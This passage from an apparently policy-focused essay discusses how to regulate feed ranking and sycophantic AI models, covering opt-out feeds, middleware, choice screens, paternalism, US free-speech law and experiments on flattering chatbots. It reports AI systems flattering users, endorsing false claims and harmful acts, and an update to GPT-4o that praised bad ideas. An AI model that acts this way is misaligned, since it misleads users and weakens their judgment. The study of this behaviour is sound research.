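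The closest American counterpart to Article 38 is the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, which Senator John Thune first introduced in 2019. It would require large platforms to tell users when a ranking relies on personal data they did not expressly provide for that purpose, and to let them switch to a ranking that doesn't use such data. That ranking could still use the accounts they follow or the search terms they enter. The Senate passed a version in July 2024, by 91 votes to 3, as part of a bill on children's online safety, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

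States have acted on behalf of minors, mostly by letting parents choose. California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both passed in 2024, bar platforms from showing children feeds personalised from their data unless a parent consents, which in effect makes a feed without profiling the default. A federal appeals court let most of California's law stand in September 2025, and the law's age-check requirement begins on 1 January 2027. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the attorney general finalises the rules she proposed in September 2025.

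### Letting outsiders do the ranking

All these laws leave the platform to design the alternative feed, and a company that earns its money from the profiled feed has little reason to make the alternative good. In 2020, a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama developed a "middleware" proposal that would give this job to an outside provider of the user's choice. The platform would keep the accounts and posts, and would send the posts available to a user to her provider. The provider would score them by its own published criteria, and the platform would display them in order of score.

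The tenant could choose a ranking run by a local newspaper that alternates posts for and against the rent cap, while her neighbour could choose one run by a church or a trade union. Officials would not have to draw up a list of viewpoints. If she disliked the newspaper's categories, she could change provider without leaving her friends behind, as she would have to if she left the platform.

Daphne Keller, a Stanford lawyer who is sympathetic to letting outside providers rank users' feeds, has described several obstacles. A provider must process a huge volume of posts quickly, and it needs income, which the platform does not want to share. Judging content in many languages is expensive, and every provider would have to repeat much of the work. Privacy may be the hardest problem, because a user who lets an outsider rank her feed also hands over her friends' posts without their consent.

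Some of this exists on a small scale. The social network Bluesky lets people subscribe to feeds that outsiders have built. Utah's Digital Choice Act, passed in 2025 and effective 1 July 2026, requires social media companies to let users move their data and connect with rival services, which would make it easier for outside providers to operate. Courts may add an incentive. Hof (2026), in *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological*, describes a German court that named Bluesky and Mastodon as examples of networks that could keep their protection from liability for what users post. Hof says the court misunderstood how Bluesky's feeds work, but its reasoning about user control could still help such networks. If other courts agreed, a platform could reduce its legal risk by giving up some control over ranking.

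Middleware would not necessarily expose anyone to more disagreement. A political party could run a popular ranking that removed its opponents. Fukuyama's group mainly wanted to weaken the platforms' power over public debate, and many one-sided rankings would do that as well as balanced ones.

### Settings and published rules for assistants

AI companies let users choose how their assistants respond, though no law required them to. OpenAI added four personalities to ChatGPT in August 2025, including a "Cynic" and a supportive "Listener". In November it revised the list, which then included "Professional", "Friendly", "Candid" and "Efficient", and in December it added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Anthropic's Claude has selectable writing styles. Users of both products can also write standing instructions, such as a request for objections to every plan.

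These settings mostly govern tone. An assistant set to be candid may drop the compliments but still accept a false premise, and a warm one can kindly tell the student that four hours of sleep is too little. When OpenAI launched the first four personalities, it said they all met its internal standard on sycophancy, so it did not intend the friendlier ones to be less honest. Users cannot easily check this, but a disclosure rule could help by requiring companies to publish, for each setting, how often the model endorses a false claim and how often it disputes a true one.

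Companies publish how they want their models to behave. The sycophancy section of OpenAI's Model Spec says the model should be a firm sounding board instead of a source of praise, and should give the same facts however the user phrases her question. If she insists on an approach the model has advised against, it may briefly disagree but should then respect her wishes, within the document's other limits. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, likewise rules out flattery and the pursuit of engagement for its own sake. It calls for honest opinions and respect for people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and it allows users to request blunt feedback.

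Under either document, an assistant should disagree once, telling the student clearly that her plan will probably lower her marks, and then help her draw up the timetable if she still wants it.

A specification, like the statement of parameters that Article 27 requires from platforms, does not guarantee how the product will behave. OpenAI's February 2025 version said the model should not be sycophantic, but the GPT-4o update released two months later flattered users excessively. Publishing the rule did give outsiders a standard to hold the company to. In the United States, a firm that advertised such a standard while knowing that its product fell short might also face a claim for deception.

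### A feed without profiling can be narrower

The tenant's engagement-ranked feed in the earlier example had an entropy of 0.92 bits, with eight of its ten posts for the rent cap. Suppose she follows 20 accounts that post equally often, and 18 of them support the cap while two oppose it. If she switches to a feed of followed accounts, ten posts will typically include nine for the cap and one against, and the entropy will fall to 0.47 bits. The new feed no longer depends on the company's guesses about her, but her own choice of accounts is more one-sided than the ranked feed was.

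A list of the most popular posts in the country would also satisfy Article 38. Everyone would see the same list, which would serve Sunstein's wish for shared experience, but a minority view would appear only when it happened to be popular. The law governs what data a ranking may use, but not its purpose. The political effects may also be small, since moving Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed before the 2020 US election barely changed their political attitudes.

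### The people who never open the settings

Most people keep the default setting, and those who keep a flattering one may be the people it harms most. A confident user who enjoys argument will look for the candid setting, but someone who relies on an assistant for approval has no reason to look for it and may not realise that she is being flattered.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 200 rely heavily on the assistant's approval. Suppose that only 5% of those 200, and 15% of the others, would turn off flattery if they had to find the setting themselves. If a screen made everyone choose at the start, those shares would be 30% and 50%. If flattery were off by default, 70% and 90% would leave it off.

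| Design | Heavy reliers without flattery, of 200 | Others without flattery, of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering default, candid option | 10 | 120 |
| Choice screen, no default | 60 | 400 |
| Neutral default, flattering option | 140 | 720 |

The percentages are invented. The order of the rows follows from the assumption that people tend to keep the assistant they start with, and the gap between the columns from the assumption that those who most want approval are least willing to give it up. All three designs let users choose either assistant, but the last reaches 14 times as many of the people at greatest risk as the first.

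European competition regulators have long used choice screens to reduce the advantage of preinstalled web browsers. These screens need enforcement. In 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million because a browser screen it had promised did not appear for some 15 million Windows users. The results also depend on how the options are presented. Even without labels, a small majority in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues picked the sycophantic assistant, and a screen that labeled the options "supportive" and "critical" might produce a larger one. A fairer screen would show how each version answers the same questions, including one where the user is wrong.

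Another reply is to ask users at the moment of decision whether they want to hear disagreement. When the student wrote that she planned to sleep four hours, the assistant could have offered a button marked "What is the case against this?" She would not have needed to know that a setting existed, or to accept criticism of everything else she wrote that week. The difficulty is how often to ask. The Digital Services Act lists repeated requests to reconsider a choice among the practices on which the Commission may issue guidelines, and users would soon ignore a button under every message, as they do cookie notices.

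The remaining option is a neutral default that users can switch to a flattering one, as JCOTS suggested. This protects people who never change their settings, but it requires more work from a regulator than disclosure does, because someone has to define "neutral". If companies wrote their own definitions, they could call almost any assistant neutral, so the rule would need to include a test of how the default behaves when users are wrong and when they are right.

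## The case against rules on what a tool says

A rule that made neutral assistants the default would need an official test of neutrality, and some critics think the state should not write one. They argue that adults should be free to choose their own advisers, even flattering ones, that an assistant's answers are speech, and that officials would define neutrality to suit themselves.

### An adult who asks for encouragement

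Suppose a 45-year-old nurse plans to leave her job and put €40,000 of savings into a café. She has no debts or dependants, and she knows how often cafés fail. She has made up her mind and asks an AI assistant to cheer her on. A ban on flattery might stop the assistant from calling her plan brilliant, and a duty to challenge users would make it argue with her.

Mill would have rejected both rules if they exist only to protect her. Under his harm principle, society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, and "his own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Her friends may warn her or beg her to reconsider, but the decision is hers.

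In *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill. One is utilitarian and creates only a presumption against interfering, since officials will sometimes judge a person's interests better than she does. The other is that choosing for oneself has value regardless of the outcome. Even this argument permits some interference. Mill would not enforce a contract in which a person sold herself into slavery, because slavery would end the freedom that made her choice worth respecting.

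Philosophers disagree about when the state may interfere with a person's choices for her own good. A soft paternalist would interfere only to make sure she is acting knowingly and voluntarily, while a hard paternalist would sometimes stop her even if she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* explains the difference with Mill's example of a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him because he speaks another language, a soft paternalist would hold him back until someone finds out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist has to let him. The nurse knows the odds, so a soft paternalist has to let her have her praise.

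Binding the company instead of the nurse would not make the rule much less paternalistic. The encyclopedia calls it impure paternalism to ban the manufacture of cigarettes for the sake of smokers. The ban restricts the manufacturer, but it is still meant for the good of customers who have accepted the risk.

Rules about flattery and disagreement also influence people's beliefs before they affect anyone's actions. Philosophers call this epistemic paternalism. Alvin Goldman, who started the modern discussion in 1991, considered a narrow case in which someone who controls the evidence may sometimes withhold part of it if that makes another person more likely to reach the truth, as a judge does when she keeps misleading evidence from a jury. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's wider 2013 definition covers any interference with a person's inquiry, for the good of her beliefs, without consulting her.

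Jackson (2021), in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, replaces consultation with consent, because asking someone and then overruling her is no less paternalistic than not asking her. She adds that a person can interfere by supplying evidence as well as by withholding it, as when someone tells a patient a diagnosis she has chosen not to hear. By this standard, an assistant that volunteers the failure rate of cafés when the nurse asked only for encouragement is interfering with her. But Jackson thinks interference comes in degrees, and she doubts that a talkative neighbour who shares unwanted facts is being paternalistic at all. An assistant that offers one sentence of doubt is close to that neighbour, unlike one that objects to every message for a year.

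Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, defends some interference of this kind. He argues that people overestimate how well they reason, so they see why others should take advice and use reasoning aids but not why they should do so themselves. That is another reason to doubt that the people who most need a candid setting will turn it on. As Jackson describes his position, the interference is justified only if the reasons that concern a person's beliefs don't conflict with the other reasons that bear on the case. This condition is met for someone about to invest her savings on a mistaken forecast, but not for a widower who asks whether he could have called the ambulance sooner, since the accurate answer may only harm him.

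### When flattery spoils the choice

The nurse is an easy case for the critics because she knows the odds and what she is asking for. The case is harder if she asks whether her plan is sound, the assistant calls it brilliant because its training rewarded approval, and she invests believing she has had an independent opinion. She then resembles the man at the bridge, and a rule that protects her is soft paternalism at most. Mill himself let the state require a warning label on poisons because "the buyer cannot wish not to know" that the contents are dangerous.

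Flattery may even spoil encouragement for people who want it. An article republished by ArcaMax argues that a person never quite knows whether an obliging companion is being nice because it likes them. If the tool would have praised any plan, the nurse can't take its praise as a sign that anyone believes in her café.

People may also choose praise in the moment but, on reflection, want an adviser who tells them the truth. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes two kinds of paternalism by whose standard is used to judge a person mistaken. Internal paternalism corrects her by a standard within her own outlook, including that of her "ideal" self, while external paternalism uses a standard that is wholly someone else's. Honest advice about the café is internal if she wants a business that survives. It is external if she would rather try and fail than stay a nurse, but an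 official thinks that foolish.

This is a better argument for letting people bind themselves than for letting a regulator guess what they would want on reflection. Officials cannot observe what the nurse would want, and a claim about her ideal self can justify almost anything. But an assistant could ask her in advance how frank to be about money and keep to her answer on the evening when she wants praise.

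Cass Sunstein's *Brave New World?* (2025) helps separate the case for a default from the case for a ban. Sunstein imagines "choice engines", AI tools that help consumers choose and that the law might authorise or require. These engines would supply missing information and correct for biases that produce "internalities", meaning costs that people impose on their future selves. Because people care about different things, he insists that they be largely free to ignore the engine. Where a choice harms others, though, he allows that the engine might nudge or even require people to take the harm into account. The nurse's lost savings are an internality. If she were borrowing from her sister because of the assistant's praise, her sister would bear part of the loss without ever having spoken to the assistant.

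A neutral default is easier to justify than a ban because people who want flattery lose little. Suppose 100 people use a flattering assistant. Thirty know what they are getting, and each values it at €10 a month. The other 70 mistake the praise for an assessment, and each loses €5 a month through bad decisions. A ban saves the 70 €350 a month and costs the 30 €300, for a net gain of €50. Under a neutral default, the 30 switch the flattery back on and lose nothing. Even if 20 of the 70 also switch it on, the remaining 50 save €250. The ban produces a larger net gain only if more than 60 of the 70 would switch the flattery back on.

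A ban for adults needs evidence that nearly all the people whom flattery harms would seek it out, or a reason that does not depend on weighing total gains against total losses. Deception is one such reason. Nobody can knowingly choose to have an assistant pass off praise as an honest assessment, because they would already know the praise was not honest. Dependence is another, if people can no longer switch the flattery off. That would resemble Mill's contract of slavery, but it is a much stronger claim than that people like praise. Anyone who takes Mill's second argument seriously will also refuse to restrict one adult's freedom to prevent another's losses, and so will accept the default but not the ban.

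Defenders of a default also argue that any way of presenting options makes people more likely to choose some of them, so whoever presents them always influences the choice. The encyclopedia credits this point to Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler. An assistant must have some default manner, and a company that ships a flattering one has already influenced its users' choices.

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies to a later version of Sunstein's argument in *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026). Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek defended freedom of choice partly because they thought the chooser knows best. A choice engine that chooses better than the user would removes that reason while leaving her formally free, and *Brave New Nudge* argues that the engine's greatest danger is "that it works". This worry applies strongly to a tool that steers the nurse towards a pension fund, but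 less to one that merely declines to call her plan brilliant, because she still has to make up her own mind.

### From what users prefer to what is good for them

ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, bases its case on what users prefer. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (August 2026), it told lawmakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy", arguing that removing it would take away the reason many people use chatbots at all. ITIF cites the study by Cheng and colleagues as proof that users prefer sycophantic models "even when the models give bad advice", and concludes that users are most likely to enjoy affirming language in an otherwise safe system. It also objects that the term "sycophancy" is too broad to define.

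The study is an odd one to rely on, because the model people preferred in its experiments also left them less willing to take responsibility for a conflict. The Associated Press (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement". ITIF reports the preference but not the harm. The experiments support the claim that what users approve of can differ from what is in their interests, at least in advice about conflicts.

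People's preferences are good evidence of what benefits them when they can see what they are choosing between, as diners can when they taste their food. Someone who takes advice can tell at once whether it was kind, but may never learn whether it was right. Suppose that each time a user asks for advice, a warm tone is worth €2 to her and correct advice is worth €20. Suppose also that a flattering assistant is right 70% of the time and a plain one 90%.

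| | Flattering | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the tone | €2 | €0 |
| Average value of the advice | €14 | €18 |
| Total | €16 | €18 |

The plain assistant's more accurate advice is worth €4 more to her, and the flatterer's tone is worth €2, so the plain assistant is better for her by €2. But if she finds out only a quarter of the time whether the advice was right, she notices only €1 of the €4 and prefers the flatterer. In general, if the tone is worth w, the better advice is worth g more on average, and she notices a share q of that difference, then her preference misleads her when w is between qg and g.

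By the same formula, ITIF is right when the comfort is worth more to her than the accuracy she gives up. The flattering assistant then serves her better, and her preference is a sound guide. That is plausible for someone who wants company after a funeral, but much less plausible for a question about medication, where g is large and q may be close to zero.

An assistant could also be both warm and right 90% of the time, which in the example would be worth €20, more than either of the others. ITIF's phrase "affirming language" covers both tone and agreement, but its evidence that people enjoy an affirming tone doesn't justify telling them they are right when they are wrong. ITIF also cites research in which Anthropic found sycophancy in only 9% of its chatbot's answers. ITIF uses this to argue that rules should not cover every model, but the figure also suggests that an assistant can be popular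 without flattering its users often.

ITIF's comparison with feeds is weaker still. ITIF says that many Facebook and Instagram users preferred the personalised feed when Meta let them switch to a chronological one in 2023. But the court in the Dutch case found that Meta had made its alternative hard to find and keep, so low use would be weak evidence of what people wanted.

On children, ITIF's position is closer to its opponents' than its slogan suggests. ITIF accepts that flattery can harm some children, but it wants parents rather than regulators to decide when to restrict it. It would have companies give parents a control that restricts sycophantic language, because what harms one child may be valuable to another. Like any setting that people must find for themselves, the control would not help families who never find it.

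### A duty to air the other side

In the United States, a rule that can be defended morally must also comply with the First Amendment. The country once had the kind of duty that supporters of a mandate want. From the late 1940s, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) applied the fairness doctrine to radio and television. The doctrine required broadcasters to devote a reasonable share of airtime to issues of public importance and to give opposing views a reasonable opportunity to be heard (Magarian, 2012, *Substantive Media Regulation in Three Dimensions*).

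In 1964 a Pennsylvania radio station carried a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook and refused him free airtime to answer. The FCC ordered the station to provide it, and in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969) the Supreme Court upheld both the order and the fairness doctrine. Far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so the Court let the government require licence holders to share their frequencies. It put the rights of viewers and listeners above those of broadcasters.

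The Court refused to extend this to newspapers. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), it unanimously struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates the right to a free reply in any paper that attacked them. An editor who must print a reply whenever she criticises a candidate may criticise fewer candidates. The candidate's lawyers had argued that readers needed a right of access because a few owners now controlled the press. The Court took this concern seriously but still ruled against him. Heins writes in the *Hofstra Law Review* that the right of access "has not had a happy career in the courts" since *Red Lion*.

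The FCC gave up the fairness doctrine in 1987, after concluding that it violated the First Amendment and worked against the public interest. An appeals court upheld the decision two years later on narrower grounds. One complaint was that the doctrine made broadcasters timid. Markwordt's *More Folly Than Fairness* quotes a journalist who remembered newsroom conversations about what the regulator would think of a particular report.

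*Red Lion* is still good law, but its reasoning about scarce broadcast frequencies applies poorly to chatbots, which do not compete for them. A possible reply, that only a few companies can afford to build the best models, is close to the argument about newspaper owners that failed in *Tornillo*.

The Supreme Court considered feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a challenge to Texas and Florida laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. The majority also wrote that a platform makes expressive choices when it compiles a feed by its own standards, and that a state may not interfere "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". A law requiring viewpoint diversity in feeds would have to overcome that objection.

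Some rules may still be allowed. The majority expressly left aside feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the platform's own. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it hands the decisions to an AI. The less a company's own judgment shapes a feed, the weaker its claim to be speaking through it. Lower courts have let some rules on personalisation stand. In August, Davila (2026) refused, in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, to stop California from enforcing its limits on personalised feeds for minors against TikTok, Meta and YouTube.

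### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech

The Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. The best-known ruling came in May 2025, in a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a companion chatbot. Its maker, Character Technologies, asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. The federal judge let most of the claims proceed and declined to rule on whether the output was speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court will not decide the question in this case.

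Both sides of that debate are partly persuasive. Matthew Bergman, who founded a law centre for people harmed by social media, told Bloomberg Government that chatbot output isn't meant to communicate anyone's thoughts. His argument fits accidental flattery well, since OpenAI did not want GPT-4o to call bad ideas brilliant and had published a rule against it. It fits less well when a company has written down the opinions and manner it wants from its model and trained the model to match. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that if output had no protection, governments could restrict what people get from chatbots based on viewpoint. Users have a right to receive information, and that right does not depend on whether the machine producing it has thoughts.

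AI companies have begun to make this argument themselves. In April 2026, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block a Colorado law that required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports xAI's claim that developing a model is an "expressive act". Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* adds that xAI accused the state of forcing it to change Grok's output to fit an official view of fairness, and called the law's disclosure requirements compelled speech.

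If a court accepted that theory, even a rule about training methods, such as a ban on rewarding a model for users' approval, would regulate expression. The Colorado case hasn't settled whether the theory holds. The state agreed to pause enforcement about two weeks after xAI sued, and the court blocked enforcement three days later, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). By June, lawmakers had advanced a narrower replacement that the governor was expected to sign.

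The ruling in a second xAI suit also left the speech question undecided. xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on tools that create fake nude images, and in September a judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026) notes that the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the merits. xAI has appealed. The flattery clauses in New York, California and Connecticut are not yet in force, and the cases so far concern other kinds of rule.

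### How exposed each kind of rule is

A duty to argue the other side is the most open to legal challenge. It dictates what a company's product says, as Florida's law did, and it would apply each time a user expressed an opinion. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such a law, so the state must prove that the law has a compelling purpose and that no less restrictive rule would serve it. A button offering the case against the user's view would be less restrictive and easy to build. A narrow duty on banks to record objections before refusing a loan is more likely to survive, because it regulates how a bank makes decisions about other people.

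A ban on flattery doesn't compel speech, but a court has to read what a chatbot said to know whether it broke the rule. In the closest precedent so far, a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law that forbade social media platforms to use features they knew could have harmful effects. The judge ruled in December 2025 that the law reached too much protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). Limiting a ban to minors helps, but a court may still strike it down, as the Supreme Court did in 2011 with California's ban on selling violent video games to children.

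Supporters of such rules have a stronger argument when a company misleads its customers. The First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising, so a state can punish a firm that advertises "honest advice" and knowingly delivers flattery. But that power probably doesn't extend to the assistant's answers, because telling a user that her café will thrive is not an advertisement.

Disclosure is the safest of the three if it sticks to facts. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, states have been able to require businesses to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services. The result of a standard test, such as how often a model endorses a false claim, could qualify, but a warning that flattery damages mental health might not. In November 2025 a judge blocked a Colorado law that required social media companies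 to tell minors about the health effects of using their platforms (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025). California's warning labels now face a similar lawsuit (Bilyk, *No 1st Amend exception for CA*, 2026).

| Rule for adults' assistants | Strongest legal argument against it | Best defence | Risk in US courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must argue the other side | The state is dictating speech, as in *Tornillo* | Output that nobody wrote is not speech | Very high |
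| Must not flatter | The rule depends on what the answer says | The company is misleading customers | High, lower for false advertising |
| Must publish test results | The state is compelling a statement | The statement is factual and undisputed | Moderate to low |

These predictions are based on cases about other media, and one Supreme Court decision on chatbots could change all of them. They also don't cover Europe, where legislatures have more room to regulate speech.

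### Who decides what the other side is

Supporters of honest AI might come to regret a ruling that chatbot output is not speech. A state that could forbid flattery on that ground could also require an assistant to praise the governor. The fairness doctrine gave officials much less power, and politicians still misused it. The journalist Fred Friendly found in the 1970s that Democrats under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson had encouraged demands for reply time to burden hostile right-wing stations. The party had also helped finance the book by Cook that provoked the attack in *Red Lion*.

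The US order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, is a modern example of a government specifying a model's neutrality. It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where evidence is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

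Few people would object to most of this, and the first principle would count against a sycophantic model. The problem is the order's examples. The only ideology it names as distorting AI is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among that ideology's components. One of its examples of failure, an image generator that changed the race of the Founding Fathers, was a plain error. But researchers and voters disagree about whether systemic racism exists and how much it explains. A vendor that reads the order will know which answer is more likely to cause trouble, although the text requires only neutrality. A later president could keep both principles and replace the examples.

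The order's methods are milder than its language. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing rules by March 2026. Vendors can largely comply by handing over documents, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses, and by giving users a way to report bad answers. A government may also be choosier as a customer than as a regulator, and could reasonably refuse to buy an assistant that flatters its generals about their troops' readiness. Still, a vendor that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay to shut the system down, and companies may prefer to sell everyone the version that satisfies the government.

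The same administration has also invoked truthful output to oppose state AI laws. In its December 2025 order discouraging such laws, it objected that Colorado's might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. When xAI challenged the Colorado law in court, the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintended disparities while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that this was the department's first intervention against a state's AI rules. Colorado and Washington disagreed about whether the law removed bias from AI systems or added it. A federal rule requiring assistants to present "the other side" would let whichever party was in power decide such disputes.

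Companies already decide what counts as neutral, so a ban on official standards would leave that power with them. The better reply is to write rules that do not require officials to take a side on the disputed question. A regulator could have testers ask an assistant the same factual question twice, once as a supporter of a rent cap and once as an opponent, and require the factual part of the two answers to match. For the café plan, testers could present it once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the assessments.

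A test like this works for a ban on flattery but not for a duty to argue the other side, because someone would first have to define what the other side is. It would also miss a model that gave every user the same false answer. Officials would still choose the questions, and they could embarrass a company for political reasons by asking only about one party's favourite topics. This abuse would be easier to spot if officials published the questions after each round and let rival parties and outside researchers contribute some of them.

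## Whether agreeable assistants harm their users

A rule against flattering adults needs evidence that flattery hurts them. Users' own opinions don't help much, because most people like an assistant that agrees with them. Researchers have instead randomly assigned people to more or less agreeable assistants and compared what they thought, felt or did afterwards. In several of these experiments, a sycophantic assistant made people surer of themselves or more extreme. In the broadest one, an ordinary assistant drew people away from their first inclination, even though it mostly argued for that inclination. Much of this conflict comes from differences in what the researchers compared their assistants with.

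### Quarrels and friendships

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models take the user's side. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. In the advice requests, the models endorsed the writer's action far more often than human advisers, who endorsed it 39% of the time. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful acts.

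The headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do (50% in the 2025 preprint), appears to be roughly the average gap across the three collections. It partly reflects the choice of cases, because one collection included only Reddit posts whose readers had blamed the writer, so its human affirmation rate was zero by design.

The preprint included two experiments with 1,604 people, and the version published in *Science* in March 2026 added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 people. In two of the three, people imagined themselves in a Reddit dispute and read an answer that either defended or criticised what they had done. In the other, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds. The table shows how far the group that received sycophantic answers differed from the other group, in points on a seven-point scale.

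| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, adviser described as human or AI (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute, 50% of the group given sycophantic answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. A friendly tone made no difference to people's judgment of the dispute, and neither did telling them that the answer came from an AI. This supports Oduro's doubt that notices saying a chatbot is not human will protect anyone.

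The weak point of the live experiment is its comparison group. Cheng and colleagues used a harsh form of assigned opposition, telling the second assistant to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. When asked how far they were in the right, people who talked to this assistant rated themselves at about 4.2 out of 7, and people who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves at about 5.2. People who had talked to neither might have given a rating of 4.3, in which case flattery caused most of the difference, or 5.1, in which case criticism did. The researchers did not include a neutral group because they found that people often took neutral answers as approval.

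The sycophantic assistant was more realistic, since it endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial products do. But the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some of the 800 people may not have owed anyone an apology. They also recorded people's intentions immediately after one conversation, not whether anyone later reconciled.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic and neutral assistants and found smaller effects. In a test with 1,099 people, users who discussed a conflict once with the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than users who talked to the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues asked slightly different questions, but the result suggests that condemnation produced part of the gap they found.

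In five main studies with 3,075 people in all, Ibrahim and colleagues examined how flattery from an AI assistant affects users' relationships. People said they wanted understanding and reassurance mainly from friends and family, but valued practical information about equally from a person or an AI. The sycophantic assistant did better than the neutral one on understanding and reassurance, but not on information. After one conversation with the sycophantic assistant, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend or partner understand them, and felt less need to discuss the matter further.

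In the longest study, researchers assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant were to have 12 conversations over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. This difference is a fifth of a standard deviation, which means a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic assistant would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the neutral one about 56% of the time. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but came closer to treating the assistant as equal to friends and family as a source of advice.

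The satisfaction result is tentative because the researchers had registered it in advance as an exploratory measure, and only one of their four main outcomes, the shift towards asking the AI for advice, showed a clear effect. Flattery did not measurably change people's intellectual humility, how well they felt other people understood them, or how they rated themselves against the average person. The researchers had also chosen topics on which approval could be harmful, such as ending a friendship, so everyday use might do less harm. But the study could also have underestimated the harm, because its assistants did not retain past conversations, as commercial ones often do, and three weeks is a short time to observe changes in a friendship.

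Compared with users of the sycophantic assistant, users of the challenging one felt less understood, found it less helpful, felt worse after talking to it and were less inclined to act on its advice. They were also less certain of their own views, which supporters of challenging assistants may count as a success. Despite the difference in mood after conversations, emotional well-being over the three weeks did not differ between users of the sycophantic assistant and users of the other two.

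### Opinions and certainty

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, ran three experiments on attitudes to gun control, abortion, immigration and healthcare, with 3,285 people. According to Iyer's (2025) summary in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, a brief conversation with a chatbot told to validate the user made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain. A chatbot told to disagree made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. An ordinary chatbot given neither instruction had no significant effect on extremity, which surprised the researchers.

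These shifts are small, and a more extreme opinion is not always a worse one. The cause of the shifts matters more for a regulator. In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated facts from validation and found that one-sided facts made people more extreme, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. A law against excessive praise, like California's, would remove the validation people enjoy but leave the one-sided facts that change their opinions.

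*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested something closer to disagreement on the merits. Its "objective" assistant was told to judge claims on the evidence and to hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. Two hundred people each discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with this assistant, the unmodified model, or one of two sycophantic versions. They changed their opinion at least slightly in about 37% of discussions, whichever assistant they had. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective assistant and 3.6% with the unmodified model, but the evidence for a difference across all four versions was borderline.

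Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that confidence can rise without anybody reasoning badly. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, each person thinks explanation A is 60% likely and explanation B 40% likely. When asked for their view, 60 say A and 40 say B. Explanation A predicts A-type examples 80% of the time and B-type examples 20% of the time, and explanation B predicts the reverse. A sycophantic assistant picks its example according to the explanation the user named, so 48 of the 60 people who said A see an A-type example, as do 8 of the 40 who said B.

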